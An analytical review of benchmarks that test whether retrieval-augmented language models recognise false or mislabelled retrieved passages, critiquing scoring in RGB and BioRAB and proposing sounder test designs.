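An early benchmark, RGB, had already scored recognition and right answers separately. *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, and *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) still uses it. One of its four parts has 200 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that ChatGPT was likely to know. The researchers found documents with the answers and replaced the answers by hand with false ones.

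RGB's instruction warned the model that documents might contain errors, whereas the prompt in *RAGSTRESS* was neutral. If the model found any errors, it had to write "There are factual errors in the provided documents" and then give the correct answer. The error detection rate is how often the model reported errors, and the error correction rate is how often it then answered correctly.

ChatGPT's accuracy on the English questions fell from 89% without documents to 9% with the false ones. By the count of a model used as a judge, it reported errors in 7% of cases, and its correction rate was 57.14%, or four out of seven. If all these figures describe the same 100 answers, they fill all four cells:

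| ChatGPT, English | Reported an error | Didn't report one |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 4 | 5 |
| Answered wrongly | 3 | 88 |

In Chinese, the same calculation gives 17 right answers, only one of which came with a report of an error. All 17 would count as successes for ChatGPT in a robustness score. The numbers are tiny and the model is long out of date, but the scoring separates resisting bad context from recognising it, while later benchmarks merge the two. However, every document set in this part contained errors, so a model that always reported errors would have a perfect detection rate.

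### Does a sceptical prompt improve recognition?

Telling a model to be suspicious of retrieved passages can improve its score on false ones in two ways. It might help the model identify the false passages, or it might make the model rely on memory whatever the passage contains. Testing the model with correct passages can distinguish the two, because a model that simply relies on memory will lose the benefit of those passages.

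Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran this comparison on six models. Each question offered the right answer, a planted wrong answer and "I don't know". The sceptical prompt added two options, each of which called the context incorrect and chose one of the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, with a single passage written to support either the wrong or the right answer:

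| | No passage | False, neutral prompt | False, sceptical prompt | Correct, neutral prompt | Correct, sceptical prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 87 | 37 | 25 | 96 | 97 |
| GPT-4 | 86 | 43 | 75 | 97 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 47 | 78 | 96 | 96 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76 | 34 | 33 | 98 | 97 |
| Llama-3-70B | 83 | 39 | 43 | 99 | 99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66 | 23 | 69 | 80 | 91 |

These results rule out the explanation that GPT-4o relied more on memory to the same degree for correct and false passages. To score 78% with false passages that way, it would have to answer from memory about 90% of the time (0.9 × 87 ≈ 78). It would then score only about 88% with correct passages, even if it followed them perfectly the rest of the time, but it scored 96%.

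GPT-4o may therefore have judged the passages, or it may have relied on its memory when it was confident of an answer and on the passage when it wasn't, which requires no judgement of the passage. Questions that a model answers confidently but wrongly would distinguish these explanations. Given a correct passage, a model that can judge passages should accept it, while a model guided only by its own confidence should reject it. The published scores also don't distinguish a model that called the context incorrect from one that only picked the right answer.

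Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions are a different sign of recognition. Under the neutral prompt, it chose "I don't know" for 64% of questions with a false passage and 18% with a correct one. The prompt offered that option for when the model couldn't find an answer, but the false passages stated one outright. This suggests that Claude often detected the conflict and abstained because of it. Under the sceptical prompt, it abstained on only 12% of questions with a false passage, and much of its gain came from answering questions on which it had previously abstained.

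The weaker models gained little or got worse, although GPT-3.5 could answer as many of the questions on its own as GPT-4o. Telling a very small model that it may ignore the context doesn't help much either. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters scored 12.5% when told to use the context only if it helped, compared with 12.0% when told to answer from the context and 19.5% with no retrieval.

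### Frontier models with web search

Newer models still follow false search results. For 418 questions, Yang, Song and colleagues rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one. The 14 models they tested repeated the wrong answer in 68.0% of cases on average, and in 56.4% of cases where they had answered correctly without searching. On a subset of the questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated it about half the time, and in 33.3% to 40.0% of cases where they had answered correctly without searching.

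Some of this deference is reasonable, since a model's memory of who holds an office may be out of date. But the 14 models still gave up more than half of their right answers on questions whose answers never change, such as the one about Laika.

Across web search and code, the models warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content, and a single model, Muse Glimmer, gave most of those warnings. The models showed more recognition in their reasoning than in their answers. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite repeated a false search result, 62.8% of the available summaries of its reasoning mentioned a conflict, but it mentioned the conflict in none of the matching answers. These rates come only from runs in which the model followed false content, so they don't measure how often it also questions correct results.

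The researchers then gave six of the models extra instructions:

| Instruction | Repeated the false answer | Accuracy with correct results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% |
| Compare the results with prior knowledge | 67.6% | 90.9% |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% | 94.2% |
| Report conflicts and explain the answer | 72.0% | 93.3% |

Asking for a comparison reduced the errors most, but it also lowered accuracy when the results were correct, so part of the effect was indiscriminate doubt. Asking for verification did not lower that accuracy, though the models still repeated most of the false answers. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) also checks for indiscriminate doubt, by running ten model families with a standard and a cautious prompt on both clean and poisoned pages.

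In all these tests, a model could be robust just by sticking to what it remembered. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) removed that possibility by inventing four small worlds with 15,476 articles about people, companies and events that don't exist. They dropped any question that GPT-5 could answer without searching. In half the runs, they put one false article at the top of the first search results and left the true articles available below it and through further searches.

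With the false article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%. To resist the article, a model had to detect that other sources didn't support it, and the models showed little sign of doing so. GPT-5 made about as many tool calls per question with the false article (6.61) as without it (6.45), and the models' stated confidence stayed high. A small group of people who used the same search tool on questions from one of the worlds scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

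## The negative awareness test and what its scores show

BioRAB is a benchmark of biomedical tasks in which a model gives an answer and judges the text it retrieved. The test then checks that judgement against the answer. Li and colleagues introduced it in a preprint in May 2024 and published an expanded version in *Science Advances* in November 2025. They conclude that models struggle to recognise which examples would help them. That may be true, but most of their scores can't show it because of how the test defines and counts correct judgements.

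### How the test works

BioRAB retrieves labelled examples instead of passages. It has five kinds of task:

- In triple extraction, the model finds a fact in a sentence and writes it as two things and the relation between them, such as "Infusion, treats, rat". The datasets are ADE, ChemProt and GIT.
- In link prediction, it names the relation between two things, such as ethanol and the gene GABRA1. The main datasets are PHarmKG and Hetionet.
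- In text classification, it decides whether a sentence reports a drug's side effect (Ade-corpus-v2), whether a triple follows from a sentence (SemClass), or which social circumstance a clinical note describes, such as housing or employment (SDoH, a private dataset).
- In question answering, it takes multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams (MedMCQA).
- In natural language inference, it decides whether a hypothesis is consistent with a premise (BioNLI).

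The preprint covers nine datasets and three open models: LLaMA2-13B, MedLLaMA-13B (a medical model) and LLaMA3-8B. The journal version has 11 datasets and adds Phi4 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. All five models are small and old by current standards. Each model used BM25 and two retrievers that compare embeddings, Contriever and MedCPT.

The document store is the task's own training set, which for Ade-corpus-v2 holds 4,000 labelled sentences. The retriever finds the sentence most similar to the new input, and the prompt shows that sentence with its label. BioRAB tests four abilities, each with a different change to the store. It removes the labels, makes some of them wrong, mixes in examples from other tasks, or, in the negative awareness test, makes every label wrong.

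One input from Ade-corpus-v2 describes a patient who received tacrolimus to prevent a graft-versus-host reaction. It reports no side effect, so the correct label is "False". The example in the prompt is the sentence about the shrinking hemangioma, whose correct label is also "False". The negative awareness test would give that example the wrong label, "True". The model has to classify the tacrolimus sentence and judge whether the hemangioma example is "negative".

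Li and colleagues then divide the inputs by whether the model's answer was right:

- *l*ᵗ is the number of inputs that the model answered wrongly. The paper calls their examples "true negatives", on the assumption that the wrong label did damage.
- *l*ᶠ is the number that it answered correctly. The paper calls their examples "false negatives", because the wrong label did no damage.
- *t* is the number of wrongly answered inputs for which the model called the example negative.
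- *f* is the number of correctly answered inputs for which it said the example was not negative.

The test reports two rates:

$$\text{true negative awareness rate} = \frac{t}{l^t} \qquad \text{fake negative awareness rate} = \frac{f}{l^f}$$

These names don't have their usual statistical meanings. A model that scored high on both would flag an example when its own answer is wrong and accept the example when that answer is right.

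### Wrong labels often cost little

The robustness tests show how much the wrong labels hurt performance. The table gives F1 in percent, which combines precision (the share of a model's outputs that are right) and recall (the share of the expected outputs that it found). When a task has exactly one output per input, F1 is the percentage of right answers. BioNLI's score is an average over its classes.

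| Dataset | No example | Correct labels | 20% wrong | 80% wrong | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | 26.76 | 45.65 | 45.06 | 30.07 | 39.98 |
| GIT | 42.05 | 75.24 | 73.03 | 74.84 | 74.81 |
| PHarmKG | 97.60 | 98.00 | 97.40 | 97.80 | 97.60 |
| Hetionet | 78.54 | 90.40 | 94.80 | 85.26 | 76.60 |
| Ade-corpus-v2 | 96.40 | 96.80 | 95.80 | 95.00 | 96.80 |
| SemClass | 77.66 | 79.33 | 73.33 | 75.66 | 77.66 |
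| SDoH | 74.68 | 81.43 | 75.50 | 13.34 | 0 |
| BioNLI | 63.20 | 91.19 | 87.62 | 60.09 | 58.52 |

Each row uses the combination of model and retriever that did best on that dataset, so the rows don't compare like with like.

On PHarmKG and Ade-corpus-v2, the model did as well with every label wrong as with no examples. Correct labels added only 0.4 points on each, which suggests that wrong labels did no harm because the model hardly used the examples.

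The GIT results are more surprising. An example raised the score by about 33 points, and whether its label was right made almost no difference. Yet when Li and colleagues showed the similar sentence without a label, the score fell to 1.01%. SemClass shows the same pattern, with a score of 77.66% when every label was wrong and 6.83% when there were no labels. The models evidently needed to see what an answer looks like, and Li and colleagues also suggest that wrong examples still supply a useful template. Their detailed GIT scores fit this explanation. Correctly labelled examples hardly changed how well MedLLaMA-13B found the first part of the triple (88.02% to 89.73%), but raised its score on the last part from 52.07% to 89.51%.

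*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) had earlier found the same thing for prompts with worked examples. It reports that replacing the examples' labels with random ones barely lowered scores on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The format, the set of possible labels and the kind of input text mattered more. When a model didn't know the possible labels, even random English words in their place worked better than no labels. Models trained on prompts with worked examples relied almost entirely on such simple cues.

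That last finding probably applies to BioRAB. Its models seem to have been trained on each task, since LLaMA2-13B would be unlikely to score 96.40% on Ade-corpus-v2 otherwise. Li and colleagues also mention giving models wrongly labelled examples "during training". A model that often sees wrong labels in training can learn to ignore labels, which would make it robust without checking any example.

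Wrongly labelled examples should do more damage when they closely resemble the new input. In *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024), random labels on six examples had no significant effect, which the paper attributes partly to none of the examples being a close match. BioRAB, by contrast, always retrieves the closest match. On Hetionet, BioNLI and SDoH, the models did worse when every label was wrong than with no example, so some wrong labels must have turned right answers into wrong ones.

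The zero on SDoH is still hard to explain. A model that copied the wrong label from a similar note should sometimes be right by accident, because a label that is wrong for one note can be right for another. A score of exactly zero suggests a problem with the setup or the output format.

The preprint's main example of damage is also doubtful, because missing output explains the drop in F1 better than misleading labels do. On ChemProt, F1 fell from 86.91% with correct labels to 47.79% with 80% wrong labels. But precision stayed at 82.96%, so most of the triples the model produced were right. Recall fell to 33.57% because the model produced only about 40% as many triples as it should have. When every label was wrong, F1 was back up to 83.59%.

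### The awareness scores

The table gives the two published rates for each dataset, in percent. The last column is a new calculation and not a published score.

| Dataset | True negative awareness rate | Fake negative awareness rate | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | 5.75 | 94.24 | 50.0 |
| GIT | 27.73 | 69.75 | 48.7 |
| PHarmKG | 0.00 | 63.11 | 31.6 |
| Hetionet | 1.71 | 31.33 | 16.5 |
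| Ade-corpus-v2 | 68.75 | 70.45 | 69.6 |
| SemClass | 1.49 | 99.35 | 50.4 |
| SDoH | 11.18 | 86.22 | 48.7 |
| BioNLI | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.2 |

The preprint has two more datasets. ChemProt's rates are 19.24% and 77.49%, which average 48.4%, and MedMCQA's are 0.26% and 3.92%, which average 2.1%.

Li and colleagues point out that the second rate is generally higher than the first. Neither rate means much alone, because a model can score 100% on either by always giving the same verdict. Their average, called balanced accuracy, is 50% whenever a model's verdicts are unrelated to its answers, however often it gives each verdict. For example, a model that called examples negative at random 5.75% of the time would be expected to score 5.75% and 94.25%, almost exactly the ADE result.

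Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend this measure for choosing a model to act as a yes-or-no judge. They show that accuracy, precision and F1 all depend on how common each class is. Balanced accuracy is a rescaled form of an older statistic, Youden's *J*:

$$J = \frac{t}{l^t} + \frac{f}{l^f} - 1 \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{J + 1}{2}$$

*J* is 0 when the verdicts carry no information and 1 when they are perfect.

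Li and colleagues report this average in one place, as an "awareness rate" on SDoH. It is 48.70%, the mean of the two rates in the table, and rises to 49.56% after contrastive training. Both figures are slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

By this measure, the verdicts on ADE, GIT, SemClass and SDoH are at chance (50%). Ade-corpus-v2 is the only dataset above chance, and PHarmKG, Hetionet and BioNLI are far below it. The very low scores are informative because, if a model always gives one verdict or the other, ignorance alone can't explain an average of 0.2%.

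### What the counts show

Li and colleagues don't publish the counts behind the rates, but arithmetic recovers them for four datasets. On Ade-corpus-v2, the model got 96.80% of 500 test sentences right with every label wrong, which is 484 right and 16 wrong. The published rates then match 11 out of 16 and 341 out of 484. The same calculation works for three more datasets:

| Dataset | Wrong answers | Example called negative | Right answers | Example called not negative |
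|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ade-corpus-v2 | 16 | 11 | 484 | 341 |
| PHarmKG | 12 | 0 | 488 | 308 |
| Hetionet | 117 | 2 | 383 | 120 |
| SemClass | 134 | 2 | 466 | 463 |

PHarmKG's rate of zero, which the paper cites as evidence of weak awareness, is based on 12 sentences. The one score above chance, 11 out of 16, is based on so few wrong answers that its 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 86%.

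The Ade-corpus-v2 result is still unlikely to be due to chance. If all the other verdicts on correctly answered sentences were "negative", the model flagged 143 of those 484 sentences (30%), compared with 11 of the 16 (69%) it answered wrongly. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

But the model may not have been judging the examples. In Ade-corpus-v2, "True" and "False" are both the labels for the task and the words for the verdict, so a model that misread the second request could repeat its classification. If about 70% of the test sentences report no side effect, repeating "False" for those would produce the second rate. The first rate would follow if the model had classified the sentence as "True" in 11 of its 16 errors.

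SemClass also uses "True" and "False" as labels, but here the model seems to have had a simpler habit of giving nearly every example the same label. It called at most five of 600 examples negative, so its score of about 50% really is at chance level.

The GIT score is less reliable because both of its published rates seem to describe the model's wrong answers. The model got 346 of 465 triples right and 119 wrong. The first rate, 27.73%, matches 33 out of 119. The second, 69.75%, matches 83 out of 119 but no whole number out of 346. If both rates do describe the wrong answers, 33 verdicts were of one kind, 83 were of the other and three were neither. The rates then had to add up to nearly 100%, so an average near 50% is an artefact of the calculation.

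The preprint's rates for ADE, 1.07% and 9.15%, also appear to come from a single group of inputs. The model answered 1,585 inputs wrongly and 545 correctly. The rates match 17 and 145 out of 1,585, but no whole number out of 545 gives 9.15%. The newer ADE rates add up to 99.99%, which could mean that they also came from a single group, but verdicts unrelated to the answers would produce the same sum.

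On SDoH, the model scored 0 when every label was wrong, so it gave no right answers and *l*ᶠ should be 0. Calculating the fake negative awareness rate would then mean dividing by zero, but the table lists the rate as 86.22%. Either the awareness test used a different run or one of the figures is wrong. Of the four scores at chance, only SemClass's is consistent with the counts.

The journal version's text and table also report different figures. The text gives the true negative awareness rate on ADE as 1.07%, while the table gives 5.75%. The 1.07% figure matches the preprint, so the text was probably not updated when the table was. The text also puts the ADE score with 80% wrong labels at around 10%, but the table has 30.07%.

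### A prompt that contradicts the scoring

In both versions, Li and colleagues print an instruction for the model to reply "False" when the example is negative and "True" when it isn't. In the scoring rule and the journal version's overview figure, "True" instead means that the example is negative.

The instruction may just contain a misprint. If the models really received it and followed it, however, the scorer read every verdict backwards. Assuming that each reply was either "True" or "False", correcting the error would replace each rate with 100% minus that rate. The scores at chance would stay there, since 50.4% would become 49.6% and 48.7% would become 51.3%. The others would change completely:

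| Dataset | Average as published | Average if the verdicts are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| PHarmKG | 31.6 | 68.4 |
| Hetionet | 16.5 | 83.5 |
| Ade-corpus-v2 | 69.6 | 30.4 |
| BioNLI | 0.2 | 99.8 |

The worst result in the benchmark would become almost perfect, and the only good one would become bad.

That is hard to believe for BioNLI, because it would mean that the model's verdict revealed whether its own answer was right more than 99% of the time, even though its answers were often wrong. More likely, the model rarely output "True" or "False", and the scorer counted every other output as a failure. BioNLI's labels seem to be "positive" and "negative", so a prompt about "negative information" might well have led the model to output one of those words. An error analysis elsewhere in the paper shows a BioNLI output that continued past the label into stray text.

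The ADE figures also suggest that some replies were unreadable. In the preprint, the two rates add up to only about 10%, as one would expect if the scorer couldn't read most of the verdicts. In the journal version, they add up to 100%. The best system for ADE changed between the two versions from LLaMA2-13B to the newer and larger Qwen2.5 32B, which may have followed the format better. BioNLI's rates are identical in both versions even though its best system changed in the same way, so they probably still come from the older model.

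Unreadable replies could also explain part of the low scores on PHarmKG and Hetionet. On Hetionet, 263 correctly answered inputs did not get the verdict "False". The published rates don't show how many of these got "True" and how many got a reply that the scorer couldn't use.

The benchmark's code would show which instruction the models received and how the scorer treated other replies. *Evaluating-Retrival-LLM-in-Biomedical-Domain* (Li, 2025) is an archived set of files that appears to belong to the benchmark.

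### What counts as a correct verdict

Even with a consistent prompt and readable replies, the test would penalise some correct judgements. The paper defines negative awareness as recognising whether retrieved knowledge improves or worsens the output, but it defines a negative example as a mislabelled one. The prompt includes a question about "negative information" without explaining the term, so a model might reasonably interpret it as a question about whether the label is wrong.

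A model that detects wrong labels perfectly would classify every example as negative, because every label in the store is wrong. It would score 100% on the true negative awareness rate and 0% on the fake one. Its average would be 50%, the same as that of a model that can't detect wrong labels at all.

In practice, such a model could do even worse. Recognising a wrong label should help it ignore the label and answer correctly, so most of its "negative" verdicts would come with right answers, and the scoring counts those verdicts as mistakes. When it missed a wrong label, it would be more likely to follow the label and answer wrongly, and the scoring would count that verdict as a mistake too.

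Hetionet's counts could come from a model of this kind. If all the replies were readable and "True" meant negative, the model flagged 263 of 383 examples when it answered correctly and only two of 117 when it answered wrongly. This pattern would be expected if spotting the wrong label helped the model answer correctly. If the model followed the printed instruction instead, it flagged 115 of 117 examples when it answered wrongly and 120 of 383 when it answered correctly, which would mean that it could usually detect its own wrong answers. Either reading would mean that the model has real awareness, though of different things, yet the published score is 16.5%.

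The store has no correct examples, so the test also can't measure how often a detector rejects good material, which users of the detector need to know. RGB has the same weakness.

The test also doesn't compare the model's answers with and without the example. It counts every wrong answer as caused by the label, although the model might have answered wrongly anyway. Without an example, the PHarmKG model scored 97.60%, or 12 errors in 500. With wrong labels it also made 12 errors. If they were the same 12, no example did any harm and the model was right never to call one negative, but its published rate is still zero.

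On Ade-corpus-v2, the model made 18 errors without an example and 16 with wrongly labelled ones. Some examples may have been harmful and others helpful, but the totals don't show how many of each there were. The number of harmful examples isn't known for any dataset in BioRAB.

### Designing a sound test

A better version of the test would separate two questions that BioRAB merges. One is whether the example's label is wrong, and the other is whether the example makes the model's answer worse. Each has its own correct reply:

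| Label | Answer without the example | Answer with it | Is the label wrong? | Does the example make the answer worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Yes | No |
| Wrong | No change in correctness | No change in correctness | Yes | No |
| Correct | Right | Wrong | No | Yes |
| Correct | Wrong | Right | No | No |
| Correct | No change in correctness | No change in correctness | No | No |

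A model could be good at judging an example's label but bad at judging the example's effect on its answer, or vice versa. Judging the label requires solving the example, and judging the effect also requires predicting how the model would have answered without the example and how easily an example sways it.

To fill in the table, the experimenter needs the same model's answer with and without each example, and should repeat both runs several times to average out chance. If the model needs training for the task, one trained model should give both answers. Answers from two separately trained models might differ because of the training.

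The store needs correct labels as well as wrong ones. The cleanest design shows the model each example in two separate prompts, once with the correct label and once with a wrong one. Everything else stays the same, so a model can't score well by rejecting examples that are long, badly written or off topic. *CRAB* (2025), a later multilingual biomedical benchmark, partly does this by testing both relevant and irrelevant references. It checks whether a model cites the relevant ones and is unaffected by the irrelevant ones, so a model that rejected everything would fail. But a citation doesn't show that the reference improved the answer.

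The prompt should ask each question in plain words, such as "Is the label on this example correct?" The reply options should not also be task labels, so "True" and "False" are unsuitable for Ade-corpus-v2, and "negative" is unsuitable for BioNLI. Swapping the meanings of two neutral options, such as A and B, on half of the trials would show whether a model prefers one of them regardless of meaning. It would also expose a reversed scoring rule, because the two halves would give opposite results.

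Unreadable replies should be reported separately. If they count as wrong, a model that ignores the format looks like one with no awareness. If they are dropped, the score covers only the inputs for which the model gave a readable reply. For RGB, Chen and colleagues also had ChatGPT read the replies, because a model might report an error without using the required sentence. A second model can make mistakes too, so a person should check a sample of its decisions.

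The main score for the question about the effect on the answer should be balanced accuracy between harmful and helpful examples, because a model that never flagged anything would agree with BioRAB's own labels 96.8% of the time on Ade-corpus-v2. Examples that change nothing should have a separate score, since there are usually far more of them and a wrong verdict on them doesn't reduce answer accuracy.

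A test also needs roughly 100 harmful examples to estimate a detection rate to within about 10 percentage points. Ade-corpus-v2 yielded at most 16 in 500 test sentences, so at that rate the test would need more than 3,000 sentences. Harder tasks, on which the model is often right but easily swayed, would yield harmful examples faster. The results should include counts as well as percentages, because the counts would have made the problems with GIT and SDoH easy to see.

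High balanced accuracy would not show how the model reached its verdicts. An example can do harm only when the model would have been right without it, so a model could score well without looking at the label, by rejecting examples whenever its confidence in its own answer is high. The test should therefore include a comparison rule that uses only the model's confidence before it sees the example. If the model's verdicts are more accurate than this rule's, they must draw on something else. The paired labels provide a second check. This confidence is the same for both members of a pair, so a model that relies on it alone will give both the same verdict.

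The last measurement is a system's accuracy when it keeps its closed-book answer for every example the model calls harmful. Accuracy rises only if the model rejects more harmful examples than helpful ones. On GIT, examples raised the score by more than 30 points even when every label was wrong, so helpful examples probably far outnumbered harmful ones. A system that discarded every mislabelled example would have lost most of that gain.

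## Whether models can say which passages will help them

The simplest way to find out whether a passage will help a model is to ask the model. Its reply is a stated utility judgement. The prompt might look like this (this version condenses the prompts from two studies and uses the question that misled GPT-3):

> Here are two passages, a question and a draft answer.
>
> [1] A biography of Noel Black, an American film and television director.
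>
> [2] An article about the film *Black*.
>
> Question: Who was the director of *Black*?
>
> Draft answer: Noel Black.
>
> Select the passages that help to answer the question correctly and that tell you something you don't already know. Reply with their numbers only.

In a listwise prompt, the model sees all the passages at once and can compare them, while in a pointwise prompt it sees a single passage and says yes or no to whether it will help. Either kind may include a draft answer, which researchers call a pseudo-answer because nobody has checked it. The model usually writes this draft after reading all the retrieved passages.

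A draft gives the model something specific to look for. With the draft "Sanjay Leela Bhansali", it only has to check which passages support that name. But if a bad passage has already misled the model, the draft repeats the error, and the bad passage then looks like the best evidence. In the example above, the Noel Black biography is the only passage that supports the draft.

### The first tests

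*Distilling a Small Utility-Based Passage Selector to Enhance Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) credits Zhang, de Rijke and colleagues with being the first to have language models judge the utility of passages directly, in *Are Large Language Models Good at Utility Judgments?* (2024). Zhang and colleagues gave five models ten passages per question. For Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, they used one passage with the right answer, three with a planted wrong answer, three closely related passages without the answer and three loosely related ones. The correct choice was the passage that human annotators had marked as evidence, so the test didn't check whether that passage changed the model's own answer.

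With pointwise prompts, most of the models accepted nearly every passage. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, accepted the right passage every time, but only 13% of the passages it accepted were right, compared with 10% if it had accepted all ten. ChatGPT accepted 93% of the right passages, with a precision of 22%. With a listwise prompt, it accepted only 73% of the right passages, but its precision rose to 57%, for an F1 of 64%.

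Asking ChatGPT for relevant passages instead of useful ones lowered its F1 to 49%. For example, one question was when Britain's "right to buy" housing scheme started. When asked for relevant passages, ChatGPT selected the right one and two others, including a fake that referred to "the Housing Act Gibraltar", and then answered 1979. When asked for useful passages, it selected only the right one and correctly answered 1980.

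That fake was easy to spot, because a program had replaced the year with a random name. For another dataset, MS MARCO, ChatGPT wrote fluent false passages. On that dataset, asking for useful passages gave an F1 of 46.6%, no better than the 46.9% from asking for relevant ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fluent fakes confused the judge, although MS MARCO questions also call for longer answers, which may also have contributed. If Zhang and colleagues are right, models' stated judgements are least reliable on the kind of false article that made models lose so many right answers in *RAGSTRESS*.

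The order of the passages also affected which ones the models chose. When Vicuna-7B ranked the passages, it did well only if the right one was in a particular position. To reduce this effect, the researchers shuffled the list several times and combined the resulting selections by vote. They then tested the method on ordinary search results from Natural Questions. ChatGPT answered 46.5% of the questions correctly with all ten retrieved passages, 47.7% with the passages it selected and 49.5% with those chosen by vote over ten shuffles. With only the annotated evidence, it scored 66.4%. Part of the remaining gap arose because the search didn't always find that evidence.

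### Drafting and judging in a loop

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *An Iterative Utility Judgment Framework Inspired by Philosophical Relevance via LLMs*, turned the draft answer into a loop called ITEM. In round *t*, the model *L* writes a draft *a* from the passages it selected in the previous round, then uses the draft to select again from the full list *D*:

$$a_t = L(q, U_{t-1}) \qquad U_t = L(q, D, a_t) \qquad U_0 = D$$

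The loop stops after three rounds or when the selection no longer changes. On the ten-passage test with Natural Questions, listwise prompts gave these F1 scores in percent:

| | ChatGPT | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No draft | 59.4 | 43.4 |
| Draft and selection in one reply | 66.1 | 47.1 |
| Draft first, selection in a separate prompt | 72.4 | 49.3 |
| Up to three rounds | 73.6 | 49.7 |

Nearly all the gain came from the first draft, but later rounds can fix small flaws. In one case, an irrelevant detail in the first draft led the model to select a useless passage. The second draft left out the detail, and the model then selected only useful passages.

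A completely wrong draft is harder to fix because the loop has no independent check. If the model starts with "Noel Black" and selects the biography, it will probably write "Noel Black" again. The selection then stays the same, which ends the loop. The average scores don't show how often this happens.

Letting a model reason before it selects passages also helps. Qwen3-8B scored 41.8% with its reasoning mode off and 56.0% with it on, but reasoning increased the time per question from 0.4 seconds to 31. A version of ITEM that also reranks the passages in each round reached 56.0% in seven seconds without the reasoning mode.

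### SpecUBench: labels from each model's own answers

The annotators' evidence isn't always what helps a given model, so *LLM-Specific Utility* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpecUBench, a benchmark with separate labels for each model. It covers Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3 at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all with reasoning modes off. The nearly 40,000 questions come from six datasets. Questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MS MARCO-FQA mostly call for a single fact, those in HotpotQA and 2WikiQA often require several, and the task in FEVER is to judge whether a claim is true.

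For each question, a search returns 20 passages. The model answers once without any passage and once with each passage alone. Only passages with a utility of +1 count as useful.

The researchers then had each model answer with the passages that were useful to it, and with those that were useful to the other models. The table gives the percentage of right answers on Natural Questions for three of the models:

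| Model answering | No passages | All 20 | Useful to Llama-3.1-8B | Useful to Qwen3-8B | Useful to Qwen3-14B | Useful to Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.2 | 58.1 | 76.2 | 65.9 | 65.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.7 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 74.6 | 60.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.4 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 66.8 | 76.8 | 65.2 |

Each model did best with the passages that were useful to it, next best with the annotators' evidence (67% to 72%), and worst with passages that were useful to another model.

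Some of this advantage comes from the selection method, because the researchers found each model's useful passages by running that model and keeping the ones that worked. Also, if Llama can answer a question from memory, no passage is useful to it, so a model using Llama's set apparently gets no passages for that question. Llama answers 75.5% of TriviaQA questions from memory, which would explain why Qwen3-8B scored 73.7% there with Llama's useful passages but 87.6% with all 20 retrieved ones. The results in the table are therefore better evidence that models differ in what they know than in how they read the same passage.

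### How well the models choose

In the main test, each model selects useful passages from the 20, and the benchmark compares its selection with its own labels. The prompt defines a useful passage as one that contributes to a correct answer and whose information is "new, not part of your pre-existing knowledge". The table gives F1 in percent across all six datasets:

| | Pointwise | Pointwise with draft | Listwise | Listwise with draft |
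|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9 | 47.4 | 48.4 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 46.1 | 53.2 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.3 | 47.0 | 52.9 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.8 | 43.9 | 50.8 | 50.8 |

As in the 2024 study, listwise prompts worked better than pointwise ones, and drafts usually helped. The largest model scored lower than Qwen3-8B with every prompt. These scores can't be used to rank the two models as judges, because each model has its own labels and set of questions, and a model with more knowledge is left with harder questions.

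F1 scores near 50% are hard to interpret because F1 has no fixed chance level. A model that selects all 20 passages scores 33% if four are useful and 52% if seven are. These models could probably also score higher, since reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's F1 by 14 points in the ITEM experiment.

Zhang and colleagues also compared stated rankings with a method that ranks passages by how probable the draft answer becomes when the model reads each one, without asking the model to judge them. On a measure that rewards putting useful passages near the top, this method scored between 61% and 64%, the models' stated rankings with a draft scored between 60% and 65%, and the search engine's original order scored 51% to 52%. Both kinds of ranking therefore contain information about usefulness, but a stated ranking may reflect little more than which passages support the draft.

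Better selection improved the answers only slightly. When the models used only the passages they had selected from a list with a draft, instead of all 20, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 59.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 59.9% to 61.4% for Qwen3-8B.

### The F1 scores contain no harmful passages

SpecUBench puts harmful passages in the same class as passages that make no difference. It also excludes questions with no useful passages from the F1 score. Together, these rules remove all the harmful context, because a passage can only do harm on a question the model already answers correctly, and such questions have no useful passages. The F1 scores therefore measure only whether a model can tell passages that would correct a wrong answer from passages that would leave it wrong.

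The accuracy results do include the missing questions. The table covers only questions that each model answered correctly without retrieval, and gives the percentage that it still answered correctly with passages. "Selected" means the passages it chose from a list with a draft:

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | MS MARCO-FQA | FEVER | 2WikiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all 20 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 92.6 | 62.9 |
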